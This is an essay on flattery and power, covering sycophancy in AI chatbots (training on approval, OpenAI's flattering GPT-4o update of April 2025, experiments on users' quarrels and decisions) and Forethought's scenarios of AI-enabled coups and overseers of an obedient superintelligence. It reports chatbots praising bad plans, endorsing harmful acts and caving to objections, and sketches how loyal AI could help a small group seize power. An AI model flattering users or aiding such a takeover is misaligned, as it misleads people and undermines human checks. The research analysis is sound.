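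A falling share price can influence even a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss. Mark Zuckerberg is secure at Meta because he controls most of the votes. In 2022 its shares lost nearly two thirds of their value, while investors complained about its spending on virtual reality. That November he cut more than 11,000 jobs and promised a more efficient company, though he went on spending heavily on virtual reality. He needed investors, and he needed staff, many of whom were paid partly in shares, but he could decide how far to heed them.

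### From students and firms to absolute rulers

The students spent only two minutes remembering a time they had power. The effects were small, and over twenty years of rule they might grow with habit or fade as the ruler learns from his mistakes. The students also had not sought power, whereas rulers and chief executives usually have. A dictator may ignore advice because he was always confident, and that confidence may be how he reached the top.

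The advisers in the experiments were also honest, and people would have been more accurate if they had taken more of the advice. A ruler's advisers may be lying, and then he is right to discount what they tell him. Saddam Hussein, for example, would have done well to doubt the officer who praised his modified tanks. None of these laboratory studies let advisers gain by deceiving the person they advised, so none can show whether power makes people worse at telling honest advice from lies.

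Companies differ from dictatorships mainly in what people can do when the boss will not listen. The American executives still heard bad news, and the people who brought it could keep their careers or find new ones. Officials who feared prison hid the true state of the harvest and the army, and the first cases of a new disease. Dependence seems to be enough to produce flattery, while large-scale concealment is easier to find where people also feared punishment. The comparison is rough, because companies such as Enron have hidden things too, and Park and colleagues studied only American companies.

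An absolute ruler is also free of most of the pressures that correct a chief executive. His subjects have no shares to sell, and he may stop them from leaving, as Mao did with his militiamen. He still has foreign rivals, and losing a war is his closest equivalent to bankruptcy, but it may not remove him from power. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years.

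## AI chatbots that flatter their users

American managers flattered chief executives who could offer them only favours, such as a seat on a board. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have no careers to advance, but they also praise bad plans, agree with false claims and take the user's side in quarrels. This sycophancy most likely comes from the way companies train them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

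A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Its developer then trains it further to make it useful. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers and rates them on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Finally, it adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

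Some of these ratings come from people, who compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when a rater can see at once whether an answer is good, for example by checking that computer code runs. It works badly for advice about leaving a job or quarrelling with a brother, because the results may take months to appear, so the rater never sees them and can judge only how the advice sounds. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined many such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

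Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and before this training the model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one. Out of 100 raters, 55 prefer the flattering answer. A common method converts this into a difference in score between the two answers, the natural logarithm of 55/45, which is about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2 × k), where k is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If k is 10, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 7:1, so the model flatters 88% of the time. If k is 20, it flatters 98% of the time, even though 45 of the 100 raters preferred the frank answer.

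Like the supervisor in Prendergast's model of yes-men, these raters can judge an answer only by their own opinion. Prendergast's worker has to notice this before he slants his report, but training makes a chatbot more likely to give agreeable answers even if it doesn't notice how raters judge them.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI flattery in more detail in *Alignment Without Understanding*, a theoretical paper with no experiment. A courtier flatters particular people for his own advantage and adjusts his flattery to their rank and temper, while a chatbot's habit extends to every user and every subject. Courtiers often steer a conversation towards something they can praise, but a chatbot usually waits until the user has shown what he thinks. Courtiers also flatter in front of other people, who may laugh at them, whereas a chatbot normally does it in private. A chatbot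 that has disagreed with a user will often reverse itself when he objects, even if he offers no new argument.

The remedies therefore differ. Machiavelli advised rulers to promise not to punish frankness, but such a promise would not make a chatbot franker, because it faces no punishment. Its developer can retrain it, however, which no king could do to a courtier. A user can also get a franker answer by hiding which answer he hopes for, though this would seldom work on courtiers who had studied their ruler for years.

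Some users have reinvented Plutarch's tests for flatterers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts about ChatGPT's flattery from the second half of 2025 on the discussion site Reddit. One man who relied on ChatGPT for his new company deliberately suggested bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, or asked the same question in different ways and got contradictory answers. A user can repeat these tests as often as he likes on a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations, whereas a minister would have noticed after a ruler had tried them a few times.

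### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

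The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and recent information. One was a new training measure based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main training measure, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

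A small change in how much each measure counts in training could make a model more flattering. As an invented example, suppose the main measure scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main measure counts for 80% of the total and clicks for 20%, the frank answer's advantage is worth 0.24 and the flattering answer's is worth 0.10, so training favors the frank answer. At 60% and 40%, the advantages are worth 0.18 and 0.20, and training begins to favor the flattering answer. OpenAI has not published the real numbers.

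OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the fault because, much like the thumbs-up button, it measured whether people liked the answers at the time. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the users' approval over the testers' impression and released the update.

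The company made a mistake that many rulers have made. Its advisers were honest and under no apparent threat, but it gave their vague warning less weight than a large amount of favourable data.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon be complete for paying ones. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later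 promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when its metrics looked good.

This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check which change caused the problem. It is believable partly because the company makes an embarrassing admission, that it overruled its own testers. The correction came quickly largely because the change was sudden and millions of people could compare their answers with the previous week's and with one another's. A gradual change, or one in a chatbot that few people used, would have been harder to spot. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw flattery as an industry-wide problem, and thought that fixing it would require deeper changes in how companies develop and train models.

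### How often chatbots take the user's side

The fullest measurement is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026. An October 2025 draft with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described the same measurements and two of the three experiments. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others between March and August 2025. One was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results do not simply reflect the April update.

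The researchers used three collections of text. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a columnist or a Reddit user. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the top-voted reply said they had. The third held 6,560 statements in which people mentioned doing something harmful, dishonest or irresponsible, such as forging a former boss's signature.

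| Collection | Human replies that endorsed the person's conduct | Models' replies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| Quarrels where readers blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful or dishonest acts | Not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% must be a gap in percentage points, because no figure can be 51% higher than zero. The 87% in the table is also based on this interpretation.

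The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a person who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it was not wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The 51% figure shows that the models were poor at predicting readers' verdicts, but it can't by itself show that they were biased towards the user. The researchers chose only quarrels where readers blamed the writer, so the human figure had to be zero. For this collection they also made each model answer with only a verdict of guilty or not guilty, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

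The advice requests are better evidence of bias, because the human replies to them could approve or disapprove. But Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the person had done. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 requests (29%) and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts (22%). They found the same pattern when they counted the vaguer replies in various ways, so the bias is probably real, though its exact size depends on the counting.

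### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

The draft's 1,604 participants took part in two experiments. In the first, 804 Americans imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each person read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong, then wrote a message to the other party and answered questions on a scale of 1 to 7. In the second, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the rest to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

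People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. In the real quarrels, these differences came to about one point on the scale for being right and half a point on the scale for making amends. When people wrote to the other party, 75% of those whose chatbot had blamed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had supported them.

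People also preferred the chatbot that supported them. They rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest. A machine may flatter more effectively than Plutarch's flatterers, because people do not suspect it of wanting anything.

The *Science* version added an experiment with 801 people that tested this suspicion. They all read replies written by AI, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply higher, but the flattery changed their opinions equally in both cases, so distrusting the source did not protect them. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A warm, chatty style made no difference to people's judgements, which suggests that a chatbot's flattery works just as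 well in a dry tone.

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chatbots' replies and found that the flattering ones were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider his point of view. A user could therefore be told nothing false and still get a one-sided account.

The main weakness is that the experiments only compared people who talked to a chatbot that approved of them with people who talked to one that disapproved. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to none. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. So the experiments don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry.

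The live experiment also deliberately used ambiguous quarrels, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers measured what people said they would do but did not check whether they apologised.

### When a flattering chatbot still helped

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked instead whether people decide better or worse with a sycophantic chatbot than with no chatbot. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each of them ten of 30 tasks. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, dividing money between savings and shares, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, real money depended on the result.

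For each task, people first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided right away, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to a chatbot whose one extra instruction was to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The ordinary chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and imitated ChatGPT's style.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and in all thirty tasks it tended to agree with users and flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured polarisation, the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other. If flattery pushes people further toward what they already favour, this gap should grow.

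If the two groups would have ended up $1 apart without a chatbot, they ended up about 79 cents apart after talking to the ordinary one and 97 cents apart after talking to the more flattering one. The 97-cent figure is too close to $1 to count as a difference. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 of a standard deviation, a small but real gain.

Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would push in the opposite direction.

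The likely explanation is that someone who favours a choice has already thought of most of the reasons for it. Suppose a man has thought of six reasons to buy a house and one against. An ordinary chatbot flatters him somewhat, giving five reasons for and three against, so 62% of its arguments support him. He already knew all five reasons for, but two of the reasons against are new, so he becomes more cautious. A more flattering chatbot gives him seven reasons for and two against, so 78% support him, close to the 77% in the experiment. One reason on each side is new to him, and his view does not change.

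A careful reader could have learned from Golikov's reports to Stalin in the same way, by studying the facts and ignoring the conclusion. A yes-man who only approves of a plan gives the king no facts to study.

The more flattering chatbot also made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary chatbot did, though it seems to have reduced their errors less. The flattered chief executives in the study by Park and colleagues were overconfident too.

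These results also have limits. The opinions at stake were slight, since few people care deeply how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. A smaller gap is not always an improvement either, because when a decision depends on taste, a chatbot that moves two people closer together may move one of them away from what he wants. Only the tasks with correct answers show that people decided better. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is involved.

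### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Their own conduct in a quarrel | Money, forecasts, sharing and policy |
| What the researchers compared | A chatbot that approved with one that disapproved | An ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one and none |
| What they measured | Opinions and intentions | Final choices, mostly with money at stake |
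| Effect of more flattery | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | The chatbot hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides, and its gain in accuracy was probably smaller |
| Which chatbot people liked | The approving one | The ordinary one, by a little |

Both teams found that more flattery left people closer to the view they had started with. They disagree mainly about whether today's chatbots do harm overall. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested that, by including a group with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues can't say whether a person who discussed a quarrel with ChatGPT would end up more stubborn than one who hadn't used a chatbot.

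People preferred approval to blame, and they slightly preferred mild flattery to strong flattery. Both results could be true if most people want a chatbot to be on their side without overdoing it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found that level. If so, the market will not make chatbots frank or much more sycophantic.

The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. A chatbot can add facts the user lacked to a decision about tax or investment, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. Evidence on political issues falls in between. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss four divisive political issues with chatbots. Standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, while chatbots instructed to flatter or to challenge sometimes shifted them.

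Rulers have to judge both facts and people's motives. Mao needed to know how much grain China had harvested, and even a flattering chatbot might have helped him with that if it had honest data. He also had to decide whether Peng Dehuai had written to him out of loyalty or malice. If he had described the letter to a chatbot in his own words, the evidence on how chatbots respond to accounts of quarrels suggests that the chatbot might well have taken his side.

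### Newer models and important users

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba. They sent each model the same sixty opening messages, two for each task, and counted the arguments in its first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering chatbot. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could easily be chance. If it continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more flattering chatbot.

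This test covers only the first reply, so it would miss a model that starts well and gives in when the user argues. Conlon and Schwardmann used another AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to count the arguments, though its ratings of the experiment's conversations agreed well with those of human assistants. It found no arguments in about a quarter of cases, and the researchers scored these cases as perfectly balanced, which makes an uninformative model look fair.

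It is less clear whether chatbots flatter important people more. Du and colleagues argue that rank matters little, because a chatbot has no place in a hierarchy and nothing to gain from a powerful user. But models learn from human writing, which is full of deference to the powerful, so they may have learned to defer too. An early study by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed poorly educated. This is a different kind of deference, and a well-educated ruler would be less exposed to it, but it shows that a model can change its answer according to who seems to be asking.

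Researchers could easily test whether a user's rank affects flattery by sending a chatbot the same bad plan from a clerk, a general and a president and comparing the replies. The studies so far at least show that chatbots flatter users without rank, since most of the people in them were anonymous and had no power over anybody.

### Rules against flattery

The main developers now have written rules against flattery. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI says that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them. It should give the same facts however a question is phrased, and offer real criticism when asked. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to avoid sycophancy and to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome. The constitution also rules out the white lies that most people allow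 themselves, such as claiming to love a disappointing present.

Written rules are not enough to prevent flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering update to GPT-4o, but the training rewarded something else and no test checked for sycophancy. The rule did help afterwards, because it gave OpenAI a standard for judging the update a failure.

Anderson and colleagues therefore propose that every company offer at least one version of its chatbot that it trains and judges on how users fare over weeks or months, such as whether they regret a decision. Users could choose between a chatbot that does as it is told, one that thinks a problem through with them, and one that challenges them. But the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose one. Some people also want the flattery. Noshin and colleagues found users coping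 with trauma, illness or loneliness who looked for affirmation from ChatGPT and said it helped them.

Cheng and colleagues would prefer regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a company releases a model. Such tests would cover the model as shipped, but not what a user does with it afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann removed nearly all of their chatbot's moderating effect on people's choices by adding one sentence to its instructions. A powerful user could add a similar sentence to his own chatbot's instructions, and he might not notice the difference, because the people who talked to the more flattering version felt surer of their answers.

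## Whether the overseers of an obedient superintelligence would still be corrected by other people

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and it needed those users as customers. The overseers of an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone as a customer, an employee or a voter.

Suppose a few people control a superintelligence that does what they tell it. Suppose also that its copies do most of the work of companies, ministries and armies, partly by running robots, and that nobody else has an AI of similar power. Nobody knows whether any of this will happen, and if one of these assumptions fails, other people keep some influence over the overseers.

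*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might get this kind of control. It starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Its main concern is how someone might seize power, but the people a ruler depends on can also show him that he is wrong. The report makes its argument about the future with invented scenarios and no experiments, so it can show which kinds of correction are at risk but not how likely people are to lose them.

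### Staff and soldiers

An official can correct a ruler by objecting, refusing, leaking, resigning, or doing a job slowly and badly. A ruler can learn even from slow work, because it suggests that the people who have to carry out his order think it foolish or impossible. Forethought points out that a head of state who replaced his officials with loyal AI systems would lose their discretion, refusals and leaks all at once. It worries most about this happening in bodies that exist to check him, such as electoral commissions.

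Having to win people over also exposes a plan to criticism. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that people who try to seize power today must offer their supporters a plausible justification. A ruler who has to explain his plan to a hundred officials may discover that it makes no sense, but he doesn't have to explain it if he can order machines to carry it out.

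Soldiers are the most important case. Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very unwilling to help a president break the law and would expect their colleagues to refuse too. But the law might not stop a president from having robot soldiers that simply obey him, because nobody wrote it with robots in mind.

People also can't object to something they have never heard of. A private army today needs so many workers that somebody would reveal it. Forethought expects AI could design and build weapons without any human workers, which would make a private army much easier to hide.

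In one of Forethought's scenarios, a fictional official named Nathan Reeves runs an American project to build superintelligence. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and he takes advice from an AI that nobody else can use. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He may be right about the president, but by then he has no human colleagues who understand his project well enough to argue with him.

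Replacing people is a choice, and Forethought expects it to take time. Human staff would keep some influence during the change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why that influence might not last. Organisations that insist on human supervision would be slower and more expensive, and would lose out to those that don't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. In time, fewer people would know enough about farming or medicine to tell the overseers that a plan was bad.

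### Workers and customers

People who never speak to a ruler can still correct him through what they buy and where they work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think everyday choices matter more than strikes and boycotts. A company that makes bad coffee loses customers even if none of them complains. Fear does little to distort this kind of information, because nobody has to say anything.

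Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and households buy 70 of them. If a foolish policy halves what households can buy, total output drops to 65, and no government could overlook that for long. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the share of the economy that depends on what ordinary people want.

Now suppose AI has raised output to 1,000 units. Households buy 140, twice as much as before, and the other 860 go to data centres, factories and whatever projects the overseers like. The same foolish policy cuts what households buy to 70. If the rest of the economy grows by 10% that year, total output still rises, to 1,016. The overseers would find the loss if they looked at household spending separately, but they could ignore it without harming anything they needed. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an economy like this, which looks healthy by the usual measures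 while people lose their influence over it.

Relying on taxes gives a government another reason to care how its people are doing. Governments that rely on oil money are often less accountable to their citizens than those that rely on taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. Forethought expects revenue from AI to have a similar effect.

### Voters, courts and rivals

Elections could continue under the overseers but might stop being informative. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with exclusive use of the best AI wins landslides through perfectly targeted messages. Unlike Nero's audiences, who faked their enthusiasm, these voters sincerely support him. But if his own AI gave them their opinions, a landslide is evidence only that the AI is persuasive.

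The evidence that Davidson gave for such persuasion on the AXRP podcast is thin. He cited from memory two studies in which AI was about as persuasive as the best humans. In one of them, researchers at the University of Zurich had an AI post arguments on a Reddit forum without telling its users, and they will probably never publish the study. Persuading strangers on a forum is also very different from winning an election.

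A court ruling against a leader has an effect only if somebody carries it out. If the police and the civil service are machines that obey the overseers, the overseers can stop a ruling against them from being enforced. Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems follow the law, that armies buy them from several companies, and that no single person control enough of them to stage a coup. It admits that the law can be unclear, especially in a crisis when authorities disagree about it. These rules would protect other people's ability to correct a leader by ensuring that the AI did not simply obey him, so they are hard to combine with a plan to make a superintelligence obey a few overseers in everything.

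Foreign governments and competing companies can prove a ruler wrong without anyone's permission. But Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, and thinks the first project to automate its own research could leave the others far behind. If two groups did have systems of similar power, each would have to notice its own mistakes or risk defeat.

Rivals would expose only the mistakes that affected the contest between them. The overseers would learn from a rival's better missile that their defence was weak, but they would not learn from the contest that old people were lonely or that a housing policy had failed. If people's work no longer helped their country compete, the contest might even give the overseers a reason to spend less on them.

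### Whether people would speak more freely

If most people lived on whatever income the overseers chose to give them, flattery should increase. Park and colleagues found that even the prospect of a board seat led American managers to flatter chief executives they didn't work for. Under the overseers, everyone would depend on the same few people and have no one else to turn to. People would also have less to offer apart from flattery. A ruler who needs bridges has a reason to put up with a rude engineer, but he loses that reason if AI builds all the bridges.

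Some AI researchers argue that secure power would make a ruler more open to criticism. Past rulers punished frank people largely because they feared them. Kings who lost power were often killed, sometimes with their families. Someone whose superintelligence made a revolt impossible could safely let people call him a tyrant or a buffoon, and could consider whether they had a point. He would also have decades or longer to change his mind.

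This argument fits much of the earlier evidence. Xenophon's Hiero and the dictators in Egorov and Sonin's model both avoid able men for fear of being overthrown. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow has no such fear, so he could choose the ablest and bluntest people.

Davidson's summary of *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, says the book argues that most soldiers in a coup want to be on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince them that he has already won. He may call the generals together, announce that they all support him, and rely on nobody daring to object. When power depends so heavily on what people think others will do, even one unpunished critic is dangerous, because others may conclude that the ruler is weak. Machines that obey the overseers no matter what anyone else says would remove that danger.

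In the earlier example based on Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model of the press, a dictator with plenty of oil money censors because a free press might bring a revolution. If the risk of revolution is zero, a free press is worth 500 to him and censorship 470, so he allows the press. But the press was useful to him only because it improved his officials' work. If AI does their jobs equally well with or without a free press, he would lose nothing by closing newspapers, though his security would also give him less reason to silence journalists.

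Rulers may punish candour out of vanity as well as fear. A secure ruler can still be vain, as Nero was, and will have spent years competing for power before he was safe. Even some people who make the argument from security concede that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid anyone who raises painful subjects.

People would also have to believe they were safe. Suppose a woman thinks a housing policy costs her $2,000, and that criticising it in public has a 5% chance of making the government drop it. Speaking out is then worth $100 to her. In an ordinary country, an angry official might get her dismissed, and she would lose $5,000 before she found another job. She will speak if she thinks the risk of this is below 2%.

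Under the overseers, she lives on an allowance worth $1 million over her lifetime, and nobody else would support her if she lost it. Now she will speak only if she thinks the risk of punishment is below 0.01%. The overseers would have to seem 200 times less likely to punish her than the official did. They might be more tolerant because they no longer fear a coup, but perhaps not that much more, and she has no way to check. If she says nothing, they may assume she is content.

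The overseers could promise never to cut anyone's allowance, but an AI that obeyed them would also obey an order to break the promise. To make the promise believable, they would have to give up some of their control, for example by building an AI that would refuse such an order.

### Hearing criticism and having to act on it

Even if people did speak freely, the overseers might do nothing about what they heard. Leopold II of Belgium is an example of how a ruler can fail to act on what he hears. In Belgium he was a constitutional king with a parliament, but from 1885 to 1908 he ruled the Congo as his private possession. His agents there forced people to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who failed. People who fear concentrated power often cite him because he treated the subjects who could resist him far better than those who couldn't. The usual reply is that he wanted the rubber,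 and someone with a superintelligence would not need to rob anybody.

The reply may be right about his motive, but ignorance doesn't explain why the abuses lasted. In 1904 Roger Casement, a British consul, published a detailed report on them, and the next year Leopold's own commission of inquiry largely confirmed it. He kept the Congo for another three years, until foreign pressure and parliament made him hand it over to the Belgian state. The Congolese had told missionaries and consuls about the abuses but could not make Leopold stop.

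Rulers have usually had to respond to discontent eventually because they needed people's cooperation. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society. The soldiers had the guns, but the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks that AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that even the worst societies have depended on human beings and have eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic needs. If machines grew the food and ran the cities, a government could fail to meet its people's needs for much longer without collapsing.

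| Who might correct the overseers | Could the overseers still hear them? | Could they still make the overseers act? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Only if the overseers keep some | No, once AI can do their jobs |
| Workers and customers | Yes, if the overseers look at how they live | Hardly, because the overseers don't need their work or money |
| Voters | Yes, though AI may have shaped their opinions | Only if the AI respects the result |
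| Courts | Yes | Only if the AI enforces rulings against its overseers |
| Foreign rivals | Yes | Yes, if their AI is about as powerful |
| Fellow overseers | Yes | Yes, if the AI needs everyone's agreement |

The overseers might still need other people's good opinion. Plenty of rich, safe people worry about what others think of them. An overseer who wanted admiration could earn it by governing well, and he would then have a reason to find out how well he was governing. But flattery would satisfy the same wish with much less effort, and people who lived on an overseer's allowance would have as much reason to pretend to admire him as Hiero's subjects did.

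### A panel of overseers

Under the assumptions above, only fellow overseers would be both sure of being heard and able to force a change. Some advocates of corrigible AI rely on overseers to correct each other in this way. They accept that their plan needs a principal with wisdom, a love of humanity and the strength to resist corruption, and that people should abandon it if no such person or group exists. In one sketch, various governments would choose five people for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. The AI would obey only the group's consensus, and courts and similar institutions would handle disputes among the five.

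Requiring everyone's agreement gives each member a veto, which is much stronger than a right to be heard. Suppose each member recognises a bad order half the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time.

| Panel | Chance that a bad order goes through | Chance that a good order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Five who judge separately, and all must agree | 3% | 59% |
| Five who judge separately, and the majority decides | 50% | 99% |
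| Five who always think alike | 50% | 90% |

The veto works very well if the members judge separately, but it also blocks four good orders in ten, so the panel would be tempted to switch to majority voting or to pressure whoever kept objecting. If all five members think alike, the panel is no better than a single member.

There is a good case that the members of a five-person panel would think separately, at least at first. Members of Putin's Security Council and the men around Mao at Lushan stayed quiet or agreed because one man could ruin them. A panel member with a secure seat would have nothing to fear from the other four and no promotion to hope for. Members from different countries would also bring different knowledge and loyalties.

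The differences might fade. The five would have few other equals to talk to, and would probably get most of their information from the same AI. The students in Rosen and Tesser's experiment were reluctant to give bad news even to a stranger who had no power over them, so a member might easily hold back among colleagues he would see for decades. If the five also chose their own successors, they would probably choose people they agreed with. And a member who owed his independence to his government would lose that support if AI made his government powerless.

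Choosing the members is also difficult. Critics doubt that the world's governments could find five suitable people, and at least some supporters of the idea don't trust governments to do it either. These supporters might instead ask people they trust for names, and look for candidates whom several of them recommend independently. They would favour older people who had come through great pressure without changing much, who had little to gain, and who changed their minds when they heard a better argument. Supporters admit that this might fail against people who set out to deceive them, and a seat on such a powerful committee would attract such people. Plutarch described flatterers who imitate frankness, and they would do well in interviews. People who trust one another also tend to admire the same sort of person, so the method might find five wise members with the same blind spots.

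A much larger panel would contain more disagreement and know more about how people live. Some people would include everyone alive and let the AI act only with the support of a large majority. Supporters of a small panel fear that such a majority would be too foolish to trust with this much power.

The courts meant to settle the panel's disputes would be as weak as any other court under the overseers. If four members shut out the fifth, a judge could order them to let him back in, but the order would have no effect unless the AI enforced it. The AI would therefore need to keep requiring the fifth member's consent even when the other four told it not to.

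A veto can also only block orders. If four members don't believe a distant province is short of food, the fifth can block their other orders, but he can't make them send food.

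## Whether an obedient superintelligence would deepen or repair its overseers' isolation

Overseers who no longer needed other people would learn most of what they knew from their AI. It might tell them more than any court told its king, but it might also be so easy to live with that they never noticed what they were missing without other people.

*Corrigibility Intuition* (Harms 2024) describes in unusual detail how such an AI should treat its overseer. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and he thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, with no moral values alongside it. He illustrates this with short stories about an AI called Cora and her overseer, Prince, who can also stand for a group. Cora treats herself as a flawed tool and tries to keep Prince able to fix her "flaws and mistakes", but she isn't trying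 to fix his. Whether bad news reaches him therefore depends partly on whether it helps him correct her.

Cora is fictional, and Harms doesn't present Prince as a wise overseer. The stories can show what would follow if an AI were both obedient and honest, but they aren't evidence of how a real system would behave.

### Bad news in Prince's house

Prince orders Cora to build a computer-chip factory. She later notices a buildup of a toxic byproduct that could eventually kill people. She suspects Prince will tell her to ignore it, but she still explains the options to him, along with what she expects from each, and leaves the decision to him. In another story, she invents a drug that causes euphoria and, after months of use, infertility. She tells Prince about the side effect even though she expects him to sell the drug and later claim he never knew.

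A yes-man guesses how his superior will react and bases what he says on that guess. Cora also guesses how her superior will react, but it doesn't change her report. The Iraqi commanders who lied to Saddam in December 2002 lacked this indifference. But if Prince told Cora to carry on with the factory despite her report, she would. It is unclear from the story whether she would raise the matter again as the waste piled up.

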